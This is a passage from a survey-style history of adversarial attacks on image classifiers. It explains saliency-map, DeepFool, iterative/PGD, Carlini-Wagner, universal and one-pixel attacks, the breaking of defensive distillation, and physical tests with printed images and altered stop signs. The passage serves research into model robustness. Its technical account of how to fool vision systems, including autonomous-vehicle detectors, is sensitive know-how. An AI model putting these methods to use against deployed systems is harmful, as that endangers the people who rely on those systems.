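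Very few pixels meet both conditions, so the attack scores them in pairs. In the paper's example, one pixel has a rate of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other labels, and a second has −0.5 and −6. Neither qualifies alone, but together they have 4.5 and −5.9, which meets both conditions. The attack then runs as follows:

1. It calculates the rates for the current image and finds the highest-scoring pair of pixels.
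2. It turns both pixels fully white and removes them from the search.
3. It repeats these steps until the network returns the target label or the number of altered pixels reaches a limit.

Papernot and colleagues tried to make a classifier give each of 30,000 MNIST digits all nine wrong labels in turn, changing at most 14.5% of the pixels each time. The attack succeeded 97.10% of the time and changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784, in the successful examples. Turning pixels black instead worked only 64.7% of the time.

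They also showed digits to 349 people online. People read 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly. For altered digits, the figure was about 90% if the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% if it had changed more. The study asked people which digit they saw, not whether they noticed the white dots. The dots were easy to detect statistically because the squared differences between neighbouring pixels always added up to more in the altered digits.

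Searching through pairs is impractical for large images. Carlini and Wagner estimated that each step on an ImageNet image would take about 2³⁶ operations, or nearly 70 billion, and recorded the attack as failing on that dataset.

### L2: DeepFool

The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value by the same amount, however little some of them contribute. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looked for the shortest L2 route to the boundary instead. For a linear classifier with score f(x), the answer is exact:

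δ = −(f(x) / ‖w‖₂²) · w

This is the L2 solution in the worked example, where f(x) is 1 and ‖w‖₂² is 15. For a network, DeepFool treats the classifier as linear around the current image, moves the image to where this linear approximation would change the label, and recalculates from there.

When there are many labels, DeepFool estimates the distance to each rival label's boundary and moves the image towards the nearest one. To estimate each distance, it divides the gap between the current label's score and the rival's score by the L2 norm of the difference between the two scores' gradients. It then enlarges the final perturbation slightly, by 2% in the experiments, to push the image across the boundary.

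 It usually needed fewer than three rounds.

On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's average perturbation had an L2 norm of 0.19% of the image's own, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool's perturbations were slightly smaller than those of the L-BFGS attack, and they were faster to compute. On one MNIST network, DeepFool took about a tenth of a second per image, while L-BFGS took more than four seconds.

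The comparison with the fast gradient sign method is somewhat unfair, because that method suits L∞ rather than L2 and because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave it a single ε for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images. When they measured L∞ distance on four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool's advantage was a factor of about 2–3, down from about 3.5–5 in L2.

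### L∞: many small steps

For a linear classifier, one step of the fast gradient sign method is the best possible L∞ attack, because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a network, the gradient may change sign for some pixels partway through the step, and from then on those pixels move in the wrong direction. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps in their basic iterative method:

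xᴺ⁺¹ = Clip(xᴺ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xᴺ, y)))

Here xᴺ is the image after N steps and α is the step size, which they set to 1 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. After each step, the clipping function moves any value beyond the budget or outside that scale back to the nearest permitted value. At ε = 16, the attack takes 20 steps.

Their iterative least-likely-class method is the targeted version. It picks the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the original image, then takes steps that lower the loss for that label. The chosen label usually has little in common with the correct one.

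The table shows the percentage of altered images that Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, still labelled correctly when given the files directly. Each figure comes from a separate random sample of 102 images. Accuracy on the unaltered versions ranged from 71.6% to 85.3%.

| Method | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 35.3 | 33.3 | 30.4 | 36.3 |
| Basic iterative | 28.4 | 12.7 | 26.5 | 28.4 |
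| Least-likely class | 20.6 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The samples are small, so differences of a few points mean little. The fast method showed the same weakness in a larger test on all 50,000 validation images. Accuracy barely changed until ε reached 32 and approached zero only at 128, when people could no longer recognise the pictures either. The iterative methods made finer changes that left the picture intact, and some of their adversarial examples did not use the whole budget.

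Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that the basic iterative method is essentially projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard technique for optimising within limits. It is called "projected" because it moves the image back to the nearest permitted point after each step. The researchers ran the attack many times on the same image, starting each run from a random point within the budget.

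Madry et al. (2017) investigated whether a gradient-based attack might miss much more damaging perturbations. For each of five MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at perturbations that were far apart but had very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that the experiment could not rule out a few isolated, far more damaging perturbations that gradients do not lead to.

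### Carlini and Wagner's three attacks

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner returned to the minimum-distance problem and tested each part of the method separately. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ), subject to 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

For their L2 attack they squared the norm. They compared seven versions of the penalty f and chose

f(x′) = max(largest rival logit − target logit, −κ)

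where κ sets how far the target label must lead its rivals. With κ = 0, the penalty falls to zero as soon as the target draws level, and from then on the attack only has to shrink the perturbation. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, so it rewards changes that the attacker doesn't need. Its gradient is also tiny near the original image and much larger near the boundary, which makes it hard to find one value of c that works throughout. In their MNIST comparison, cross-entropy produced L2 distances about a quarter larger for randomly chosen targets.

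To handle the box constraint, they wrote the altered image as

x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

and searched over w. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so every pixel value automatically lies between 0 and 1. This let them use Adam, a common optimisation algorithm that cannot enforce such limits itself.

Here c multiplies the penalty rather than the distance, so the attacker wants the smallest c that still produces the target label. When comparing penalties, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each image and took 10,000 steps for each value. This required 200,000 gradient calculations per image, compared with one for the fast gradient sign method.

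L0 and L∞ needed different procedures, because gradient descent works poorly on both:

- **L0:** The attack first runs the L2 version on all the pixels. It then finds the pixel whose change contributes least, restores its original value and excludes it from further changes. It repeats this until the L2 attack fails. The saliency-map attack works in the opposite direction, starting with no altered pixels and adding more.
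- **L∞:** Penalising only the largest change makes the search switch back and forth between two pixels. The attack instead penalises every change above a threshold τ, and lowers τ by 10% each time all the changes fit beneath it.

The table compares average distances for randomly chosen targets, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The averages cover successful attacks only, and brackets show the success rate where it was below 100%.

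| Norm | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Carlini and Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| L0 | Saliency map | 56 | 58 | (0%) |
| L2 | Carlini and Wagner | 1.76 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| L∞ | Carlini and Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| L∞ | Basic iterative | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |
| L∞ | Fast gradient sign | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |

DeepFool is untargeted, so it does not appear in the table. On ImageNet, its average L2 distance was 0.91, compared with 0.32 for an untargeted version of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

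The improvement was large for L0 and L2 but modest for L∞, where the basic iterative method was already close. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, the basic iterative method found smaller perturbations than the new attack, at 0.0078 compared with 0.0092. In untargeted L∞ attacks on ImageNet, the new attack, the basic iterative method and the fast gradient sign method all averaged 0.004, about one level out of 255.

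Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could give an ImageNet picture any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel value, which changes the value by one level. On average, a change that small was enough only for untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label. Attacks aimed at a randomly chosen label needed about 1.5 levels, and those aimed at the least likely label needed about 2.6. People would be unlikely to notice those changes either.

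Perturbations this small depend on exact pixel values. Rounding to whole levels rarely affects a fast gradient sign attack with ε = 0.1, or about 25 levels, but Carlini and Wagner found that rounding could weaken their attack. When it did, they adjusted pixel values one at a time until the attack worked again.

### Defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner used their attacks to test defensive distillation, a defence that reportedly cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defender trains one network, then trains a second network of the same design using the first network's output probabilities as labels. During training, both networks divide their logits by a constant T, called the temperature, before applying softmax. The defender then uses the second network with T = 1.

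At T = 100, the second network learns logits about 100 times larger than usual. When these are no longer divided by T, softmax gives one label a probability of almost exactly 1 and the others almost exactly 0. The gradient becomes so small that the computer usually rounds it to zero. L-BFGS and DeepFool then have no direction to follow, even though the decision boundary may be as close to the image as before.

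Carlini and Wagner's penalty avoids this problem by using the logits directly. All three of their attacks succeeded on every image. For random targets, the average L2 distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and nearly doubled on CIFAR-10, from 0.33 to 0.60, though they described this as only slightly worse. On MNIST, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 did not affect the average distance, but it steadily reduced the success rate of the saliency-map attack.

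They also broke the defence by transfer, which required larger perturbations. Raising κ makes the attack continue past the boundary until the first network is confident in the wrong label. Adversarial examples made for an ordinary MNIST network with κ = 40 fooled the distilled network every time. For transfer between two ordinary networks, a κ of about 20 was enough.

### One pattern for many images, and one pixel for one image

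All these attacks calculate a new perturbation for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) looked for a single pattern v that changes the label of most images when added to them. The algorithm starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of training images. Whenever an image plus v keeps its original label, the algorithm uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would alter the label, adds that change to v and brings v back within the budget. It goes through the set repeatedly until v changes the labels of a chosen share of the images.

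"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" used 10,000 training images and an L∞ limit of 10 levels to make one pattern for each of six ImageNet classifiers. On 50,000 new images, the patterns changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels. These figures count every changed label, including those on images the classifier had already got wrong. Applied to the other five classifiers, each pattern changed between 39% and 74% of the labels. The classifiers tended to assign the altered images to a few "dominant" labels, which the attacker had not chosen.

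A pattern that works on many images has to be larger than one made for a single image. The L2 version was limited to about 4% of an average image's norm, some 20 times DeepFool's average for GoogLeNet. According to *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), people can often just make out a 4% change, which is why Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their patterns "quasi-imperceptible". In return, the attacker only has to add the pattern to a new image to fool the classifier.

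The one-pixel attack, which Su, Vargas and Sakurai introduced in 2017, reduces the L0 distance to its minimum of one changed pixel, which can take any colour. They search for the pixel and its new colour with differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidates, combines them and retains the better ones. Each candidate specifies a position and a colour. The search requires the network's output probabilities but not its gradient.

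Changing one pixel can move the score by only a limited amount. In the linear example, changing x₁ alone works because its weight of 3 is large compared with the score of 1. If the score were 4, no single input could bring it to 0, since none can change by more than 1. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack changed an average of 5.9 pixels on CIFAR-10 for the easiest target and 48 on ImageNet when any wrong label counted as success. These averages suggest that one pixel is sometimes enough for a small image but seldom for a large photograph.

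### Why smaller counted as better

Researchers in this period often defined a classifier's robustness as the size of the smallest perturbation that fools it. An attack that finds an unnecessarily large perturbation therefore makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues demonstrated this in the DeepFool paper with a CIFAR-10 network given extra training on adversarial examples. The fast gradient sign method overestimated the resulting improvement and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected. The problem was more serious for defensive distillation, an ineffective defence that weak attacks had made look almost perfect.

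Smaller changes were also harder for people to see, which made the attacks more worrying for security. Both reasons for keeping changes small applied to digital attacks. An attacker working through a camera, however, may prefer a larger perturbation that leaves some margin for error. Kurakin and colleagues found that the finer changes from their iterative methods survived being photographed less often than those from the fast method.

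Today, researchers use these attacks mainly as tests and as starting points for newer ones. PGD is a standard choice for tests with a fixed budget and for adversarial training, which teaches a network to label altered images correctly. Researchers use DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attacks as baselines for minimum-distance methods, while the saliency-map and one-pixel attacks are mostly of historical interest. *Decision-based Universal Adversarial Attack* (2020) describes newer versions of universal perturbations that use a neural network to generate the pattern or need no training images, and adds one that works without access to the model's weights.

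## 2016–2017: Adversarial images printed and photographed

Printing and photographing an image changes its pixel values, because a printer does not reproduce colours exactly and a camera adds noise and blur. In July 2016, Kurakin and colleagues released the first version of a paper reporting how many adversarial images still fooled a classifier after both steps. A year later, Lu, Sibai, Fabry and Forsyth at the University of Illinois tested altered stop signs from two distances and from a moving car.

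"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" (2016) found that many adversarial images still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed. "NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles" (2017) found that a stop sign altered by the same kind of method would rarely fool an approaching car.

### From the file to the page and back

Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method and the least-likely-class method, each at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels out of 255. For every combination of method and budget, they took 102 images through these steps:

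1. They placed the clean images and their adversarial versions on a page with QR codes in the corners, and printed it at 600 dots per inch on an ordinary office printer.
2. They photographed the page by hand with a Nexus 5X phone, in normal indoor light, pointing the camera roughly straight at the paper.
3. A program located the QR codes, used their known positions to correct the perspective, and cut out each image as a square of its original size.
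4. The classifier labelled each square.

They deliberately let the distance, angle and lighting vary, because small variations might spoil a perturbation that depends on precise pixel values, but they did not look for extreme angles or difficult light.

The team ran the whole experiment on two sets of images, one random and one they called "prefiltered". The prefiltered set contained only images that the classifier labelled correctly when clean and incorrectly when altered. The correct label could not be among the classifier's five most probable labels for the altered image, and the classifier had to give its top label a probability above 0.8 for both the clean and altered versions. This set represents an attacker who makes many adversarial images and prints only the most convincing ones.

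### The destruction rate

Accuracy on the photographs mixes up two effects, since a classifier may mislabel a photograph because of the perturbation or because it would have mislabelled the clean picture anyway. Kurakin and colleagues therefore defined a destruction rate, which considers only the attacks that worked as files and gives the share that the photograph undid:

R = Σ c(x) · (1 − c(x + δ)) · c(T(x + δ)) / Σ c(x) · (1 − c(x + δ))

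Both sums run over all the test images. T is the transformation, here printing, photographing and cropping. The function c equals 1 if the classifier labels an image correctly and 0 if it does not. An image counts in the lower sum only if the classifier labels the clean file correctly and the altered one incorrectly. It also counts in the upper sum if the classifier labels the altered image correctly after the transformation.

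Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 clean image files correctly, and an attack fools it on 60 of those 80. If it labels 15 of those 60 adversarial images correctly after they are printed and photographed, the destruction rate is 15/60, or 25%. The calculation excludes the other 40 images.

The formula works for any transformation, and *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) used it to compare attacks under several computer-generated ones. It doesn't include whether the classifier would have recognised a photograph of the clean image, so mistakes caused by the printer or camera count as successes for the attack. It also makes no distinction between wrong labels, which matters for a targeted attack because it aims for a specific one. decomposition.al's *Thoughts on "Adversarial examples in the physical world"* (2016) pointed out that the paper did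 not report whether the images kept the same wrong label.

### The strongest attack on files was the weakest on paper

The table shows the classifier's accuracy on the randomly selected images at the largest budget, ε = 16.

| Method | Clean photographs | Adversarial files | Adversarial photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Basic iterative | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
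| Least-likely class | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |

The least-likely-class method made the classifier mislabel nearly every file, but after printing, accuracy on its images was only about 11 percentage points lower than on clean ones. The fast method caused the fewest errors of the three on files, but it caused just as many after printing, which made it the most effective on paper. Kurakin and colleagues estimated that an attacker using the fast method with this limit on perturbation size could get about two-thirds of the photographs mislabeled.

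The prefiltered images show the same order much more sharply. These are their destruction rates:

| Method | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 49.5% | 32.4% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 80.8% | 77.5% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely class | 93.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 87.5% |

With about 100 images per condition, a rate near 60% has a margin of error of roughly ten points. The differences between methods at ε = 16 are far larger than that, but some differences between neighbouring budgets are not.

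A larger budget helped every method, though it helped the least-likely-class method only a little. Even for the fast method at ε = 16, photographing the images often undid part of the attack's effect. The correct label returned to first place in only 5.1% of cases, but it returned to the classifier's top five in 39.4%.

Printing and photographing the images accounted for some of the fast method's apparent success. In the method's prefiltered group at ε = 16, the classifier had labelled all the clean files correctly and with high confidence, but it mislabelled about 18% of the clean photographs. If the perturbation had had no effect on the photographs, the destruction rate would therefore have been about 82%, not 100%. The measured rate was 5.1%, still far below that.

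### Why finer perturbations were more fragile

Kurakin and colleagues attributed the difference between the methods to how finely each one adjusts the pixels. An iterative method can, over many steps, find small changes that fool the classifier only in combination. Printing and photographing the image slightly alters many of these pixel values, so the combination stops working.

The prefiltered images, on which the attacks had fooled the classifier with high confidence, offered further support. With the fast method at ε = 16, their destruction rate was 5.1%, compared with 12.5% for random images. With the iterative methods, prefiltered images had the higher rate, although high-confidence attacks would be expected to survive better. The rate was 60.0% compared with 40.4% for the basic iterative method, and 87.5% compared with 72.2% for the least-likely-class method. The researchers suggested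 that iterative methods often reach such high confidence through the delicate combinations that a photograph destroys.

The fast method's perturbations survived better at ε = 2 than those of either iterative method did at ε = 16, which allows changes eight times as large. The size of the changes therefore probably doesn't explain the difference, even though iterative methods do not always use the whole budget.

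Prefiltering exaggerates that comparison. At ε = 2 the fast method seldom fools the classifier with high confidence, so the images that pass the filter must be unusually easy to attack, while the least-likely-class method at ε = 16 succeeds on almost any image. Random selection avoids this problem, and the destruction rates for the three methods at ε = 16 were still 12.5%, 40.4% and 72.2%. The order of the methods is therefore well supported, but the gap between 5.1% and 87.5% partly reflects the choice of images.

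### What the QR codes and the printed page held fixed

The experiment tested one part of a physical attack, namely whether a perturbation survives a printer and a camera. It removed several other difficulties.

The printed page contained the whole picture, including the background. If the picture showed a washing machine in a room, the attacker had altered the pixels of the wall and floor as well as those of the machine, and all of these changes reached the camera. To do the same with a real washing machine, an attacker would have to alter the actual wall and floor too.

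The QR codes made it possible to correct the geometry of each photo, so that the image filled the classifier's input as the original file had and each altered pixel was close to its original position. A camera on a car or a wall has no such markers, and an object may appear at any size, anywhere in the frame. The photographers also stood roughly in front of the page, a condition that *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes as "approximately axis-aligned".

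The attackers also had the classifier's weights. A later version of the paper added a demonstration without access to the weights, in which printed adversarial images of a washer fooled a phone app that used a differently trained model. This showed that transfer through a camera was possible, but one picture is not enough to measure a success rate.

The team tested some individual effects, such as blur and JPEG compression, by applying them to image files. They did not vary distance or angle systematically.

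Some readers still drew conclusions about driving. In *Machine Learning Security at ICLR 2017*, a report from the conference where the paper appeared in a workshop, Krakovna (2017) wrote that adversarial perturbations "now work in physical form" and saw disturbing implications for self-driving cars.

### An early objection from simulated scans

Graese, Rozsa and Boult had already reached almost the opposite conclusion in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* (2016). They considered an attacker who alters the handwritten digits on a cheque so that a bank's scanner reads the wrong amount. They printed and scanned an image to see how the process changed it, then imitated those changes on MNIST digits by shifting them one pixel sideways, adding noise, blurring them slightly, and cropping and resizing them.

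The digits included 10,000 fast gradient sign examples, all of which fooled the network when it was given the files directly. After all the simulated changes, the network labelled 79.7% of them correctly, compared with 97.7% of clean digits given the same treatment. Cropping one pixel from the width and height and resizing the image alone raised accuracy on the adversarial digits to 78.3%, while noise alone raised it to only 28.4%.

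The most effective treatment was binarization, a routine step in text recognition that turns each pixel black or white. It raised accuracy on the adversarial digits to 99.2%. Graese and colleagues concluded that for text, adversarial examples were "an academic curiosity, not a security threat".

Their attack was easy to undo, however, because they had increased ε for each digit only until the label changed. This left less margin than the fixed budgets that Kurakin and colleagues used. Binarization also suits handwritten digits, which are already nearly black and white, much better than it suits photographs. The result is good evidence that minimal perturbations fail on scanned text, but much weaker evidence about cameras in cars, which the paper also discusses.

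### Stop signs at half a metre and a metre and a half

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai, Fabry and Forsyth examined the effect of distance, which the QR codes had largely removed from the earlier experiment. As a car approaches a stop sign, the sign grows in the camera's view until it passes out of the frame. An attack that works at only one point during the approach might do little harm.

They also tested YOLO, an object detector. A car needs a detector because a classifier only labels a picture that someone has already framed, while a detector searches a whole scene, draws a box around each object it finds and labels it. YOLO does this by dividing the image into a grid and predicting boxes, confidence scores and labels for each cell.

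They altered pictures of stop signs with three attack methods, aiming some attacks at a classifier and others at the detector. They then printed the pictures on A4 paper, photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, and ran the detector on all the photographs. They counted a perturbation as destroyed if it was no longer adversarial in the photograph.

Two of the attacks gave these destruction rates:

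| Attack | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative attack on the detector | 32% | 86% |
| Fast gradient sign attack on the classifier | 70% | 22% |

The first row shows the pattern the team expected, and most of their results went in the same direction. At three times the distance, a sign is a third as wide in the camera's image and covers a ninth as many pixels, so fine details of the perturbation merge.

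The fast attack on the classifier, by contrast, worked better from further away. Lu and colleagues thought this was because attacks on the classifier produced coarser patterns, which remained detectable at a distance. Coarse patterns had also survived better in the 2016 experiment. The result suggests that distance doesn't always protect a car, but it is consistent with each perturbation working best over a particular range.

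Lu and colleagues used much larger perturbation budgets than usual. They reported that small perturbations did even worse in the physical world, but gave no figures for them.

### A test from a moving car

The team then tested the signs outdoors. They printed eight images (two stop signs and their adversarial versions) on large posters, cut them out and attached them one at a time to a real stop sign. They mounted a webcam on the windscreen of a Lincoln MKZ and drove towards the sign several times, running the detector on two frames per second.

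The detector rarely mislabelled the altered signs. In one case, it labelled a sign as a sports ball in two frames and as a stop sign in the rest. The researchers thought low resolution and the detector's ordinary mistakes were the likely cause. In the other cases, the detector gave similar results for altered and unaltered signs.

The camera's angle also mattered, at least in one small indoor test. The detector recognised both a clean and an altered sign at distances from 20 centimetres to 2 metres. But from one particular angle, with the camera about 20 centimetres away, it consistently labelled the altered sign as a toilet while still recognising the clean sign correctly.

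From these results, Lu and colleagues argued that a car's classifier could be protected by taking a majority vote over successive frames. If a perturbation works only from certain positions, the correct classifications from other positions will outnumber the wrong ones. This defense depends on the attack failing in most frames, so it would offer little protection against a pattern that worked throughout the car's approach.

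### How far the stop-sign results can be trusted

The detector found only 65% of the unaltered printed signs at 0.5 metres and 28% at 1.5 metres. The destruction rates at 1.5 metres are therefore hard to interpret, because a detector that misses most unaltered signs will also miss many altered ones, regardless of the perturbation.

The calculation appears to have left out signs whose clean print the detector also missed. If it had included them, a completely harmless perturbation would have had a destruction rate of about 28% at 1.5 metres. The fast attack's 22% would then show almost no effect, and the other attack's 86% would mean that the detector found altered signs three times as often as clean ones, which is unlikely. Leaving those signs out makes the percentages more meaningful but bases them on little more than a quarter of an already small sample.

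The outdoor test may also have recorded very few usable frames at the short distances where the indoor tests had found an effect. The posters were smaller and blurrier than real stop signs and reflected less light, so the detector first picked them up at closer range, whether or not they carried a perturbation. At two frames per second, a car travelling at 30 km/h moves about four metres between frames. The researchers wrote that the camera had not been close enough to the sign. The test shows that these posters would not have fooled the car, but it gives little indication of how well a larger, sharper altered sign would have worked.

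The attack on the detector was also weak. It tried to disturb the detector's entire output, including the positions of boxes and labels unrelated to stop signs, and Lu and colleagues acknowledged that much of this effort was wasted. None of the attacks accounted for changing distance when calculating the perturbation. The experiment therefore tested standard methods under a condition they were not designed for, so its conclusion was limited to "existing" methods.

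### The dispute in July 2017

Both teams used perturbations designed for digital files, without adjusting them for a camera. Kurakin and colleagues found that many of the images were still misclassified after being printed and photographed, including nearly 95% of the prefiltered fast-method images at the largest perturbation size. Lu and colleagues found that the effect depended heavily on the camera's position, which changes continually in a moving car. Their result did not refute the earlier one, because Kurakin and colleagues had corrected for position.

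The teams disagreed mainly about what to expect next. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could make an example that worked under many or most viewing conditions. If not, they wrote, there was a good chance that adversarial examples were a curiosity with little practical impact.

Other researchers thought the paper's evidence supported the opposite conclusion. According to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, Goodfellow said the results showed that adversarial examples "do clearly interfere" with the detector. Papernot expected a more sophisticated attacker to design a pattern for several angles from the start.

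Within five days, OpenAI published pictures made in that way. In the accompanying post, *Robust adversarial inputs*, Athalye (2017) nonetheless accepted the sceptics' point about standard methods. He showed a picture of a cat that a classifier labelled as a desktop computer. When he enlarged it by a factor of 1.002, "tabby cat" became the more probable label again. That enlargement adds little more than half a pixel to the width of a 299-pixel-wide image, the size this classifier takes.

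The perturbation that failed after such a slight zoom was aimed at a chosen label, which may explain why it failed when other adversarial images still worked after being printed and photographed with a hand-held phone. Among the printed images, the least-likely-class ones were also aimed at a chosen label, and they stopped working most often when photographed. Forsyth told Quartz that his team had examined only whether traditional, straightforward adversarial examples would work on self-driving cars, and that the correct conclusion was "more research is needed".

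### The photo experiment repeated in 2024

In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024) followed the 2016 procedure with newer equipment and then tried to adapt the attack to it. They tested only six images, using a colour laser printer, an iPhone 13 Pro and ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier.

The unadapted attacks lost much of their effect in photographs, as they had in 2016. PGD, the iterative attack with a random start, fooled the classifier on all six digital images at every budget from 2 to 16 levels. The classifier correctly labelled three of the six photographs of these images at budgets of 2, 4 and 8, and two at 16, compared with five of the six clean photographs.

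In the adapted version, the researchers printed the current images after each of PGD's 12 steps, photographed them with the phone and calculated the classifier's loss from the photographs. A computer can't calculate a gradient through the printer, so they used the gradient with respect to the photograph as if it applied directly to the file. Brightening a pixel in the file usually brightens the same spot in the photograph, so this gradient usually has the right sign even if its size is wrong. Errors in size matter little because PGD needs only the sign.

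With this change, the classifier labelled two of the six photographs correctly at ε = 2 and none at ε = 4 or above. A change of 4 levels is very hard to see, so small perturbations can survive printing. The adapted images were less effective as files. At ε = 4, the classifier labelled three of the six files correctly but none of the photographs.

Xu and colleagues concluded that practitioners should assume physical attacks can be as effective as digital ones. Their printed-page experiment supports this only for conditions much like those of 2016. The attacker still printed the background, and the perspective was still corrected using markers on the page. The attacker also needed repeated photographs taken with the same kind of camera as the target's. The researchers suspected that even slight cropping errors had weakened the attack. A month later, *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial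 Examples* (Wang, Chou and colleagues, 2024) still described standard perturbations as fragile in real scenes, where distance, angle and lighting vary.

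## 2017–2018: Why background, lighting and the camera undo pixel-level changes

In the printed-page experiments, the attacker altered the background as well as the object, and markers on the page let the researchers correct the camera's view. An attacker who alters a road sign has neither advantage. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, described the difficulties of that situation under four headings:

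- **Environmental conditions.** The distance and angle between a car's camera and a sign change continually. Light and weather change too, and there may be dirt on the lens or the sign.
- **Spatial constraints.** The attacker can alter the sign but not what is behind it, and what is behind it in the picture changes as the camera moves.
- **Limits on imperceptibility.** A change too faint for people to notice may also be too faint for the camera to record.
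- **Fabrication error.** A printer cannot produce every colour, and it makes some error even with the colours it can produce.

Researchers still work with much the same list. *AdvScene* (2026) names printing, camera capture, viewpoint, distance, light and sensor noise as obstacles a physical attack must overcome. Neither list shows how much each one weakens an attack, and some matter less than one might expect.

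### From the surface to a pixel value

A simple model of what a camera records, for each of the three colours, is

pixel value = round(tone(gain × (average(light × reflectance) + noise)))

Reflectance is the share of incoming light that a point on the surface reflects, so it is low for dark ink and high for white paper. The average covers the small area of the scene that falls on one pixel. Gain is the camera's amplification, and tone is a curve that brightens the darker values to suit a screen. The camera then rounds the result to one of 256 levels.

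An attacker who uses ink or paint controls only the object's reflectance, and only as precisely as the printer allows. The other terms depend on the scene and the camera, and vary between photographs.

### The attacker cannot paint the background

*Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020) observed that essentially all attacks on image classifiers treated the object and its background alike. A linear classifier gives a rough idea of how much weaker an attack becomes when it cannot change the background.

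If the object fills 5% of the input, the attacker can change only a twentieth of the values. If the classifier's weights also have the same average size across the picture, each of those values must change 20 times as much to shift the score by the same amount as changing the whole picture would.

In a 224 × 224 image, 5% of the area is a square of about 50 × 50 pixels. An attack that works by changing every value in the image by 1 level would need changes of 20 levels if limited to that square, which people could probably see. An attack that needs 8 levels across the whole image would need 160 in the square, and a mid-grey value of 128 cannot change by that much in either direction. The L2 distance rises by a factor of only about 4.5 (√20), because far fewer values change.

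The factor of 20 assumes that the weights are even. In general, the factor is the total size of all the weights divided by the total size of those on the object. If the object's 5% of the pixels carried half of the total weight, the attacker would need to double the change and might not need a visible pattern.

Several digital experiments bear on how much influence the background has, and they differ:

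- *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019) used PGD to alter only the pixels outside a box around the object. The changes were almost invisible, yet Inception v3's average confidence in the correct label fell from 0.71 to 0.0002. The boxes were imperfect, so a few of the altered pixels belonged to the object.
- *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) made simple preset changes to the background, and about 60% of Inception v3's labels stayed the same.
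- *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) changed one, three or five pixels at a time. Attacks limited to the background succeeded much less often than attacks on the object or on the whole image.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each attack chose its changes. PGD can combine small effects from thousands of background pixels, while an attack on one to five pixels needs pixels that each have a large effect, and those are more often on the object. The PGD result shows that changing the background helps a digital attacker a great deal, but not that changing the object alone would be insufficient.

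Two other studies removed the background from the classifier's input, so the classifier could not use it and the attacker could not alter it. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021) used photographs of household objects in cluttered rooms. Restricting the input to a box around the object, and then to the object's outline, made classifiers more robust to the fast gradient sign method and to five steps of PGD. However, the boxes also improved accuracy on unaltered pictures by around 20–30%, so part of the gain in robustness may come from removing clutter that confused the classifier even without an attack.

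*Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) trained classifiers on the object's pixels alone and also found them more robust. Because it assumed that an accurate outline of the object was always available, it described its result as an upper limit on the benefit.

### A background that moves, and a crop that removes it

The background causes a second difficulty, even for an attacker who doesn't try to alter it. A linear classifier's score is the sum of a part from the object and a part from the background. An attacker designing a pattern for a sign in front of a hedge knows both parts. When the car moves and the sign appears against the sky, the background part changes, and the pattern may no longer be strong enough to push the score across the decision boundary. In a neural network, the gradient changes too, so some of the changes to the sign may now push the score in the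 wrong direction.

Painting the wall behind the sign would not solve this, because the part of the wall that appears behind the sign changes when the camera moves.

Tight cropping removes most of the problem. The two road-sign classifiers that Eykholt and colleagues built resize and label images that have already been cropped to the sign. A regular octagon fills about 83% of the smallest square that contains it, so in a tightly cropped picture of a stop sign the attacker controls most of the image, and the factor of 20 falls to about 1.2.

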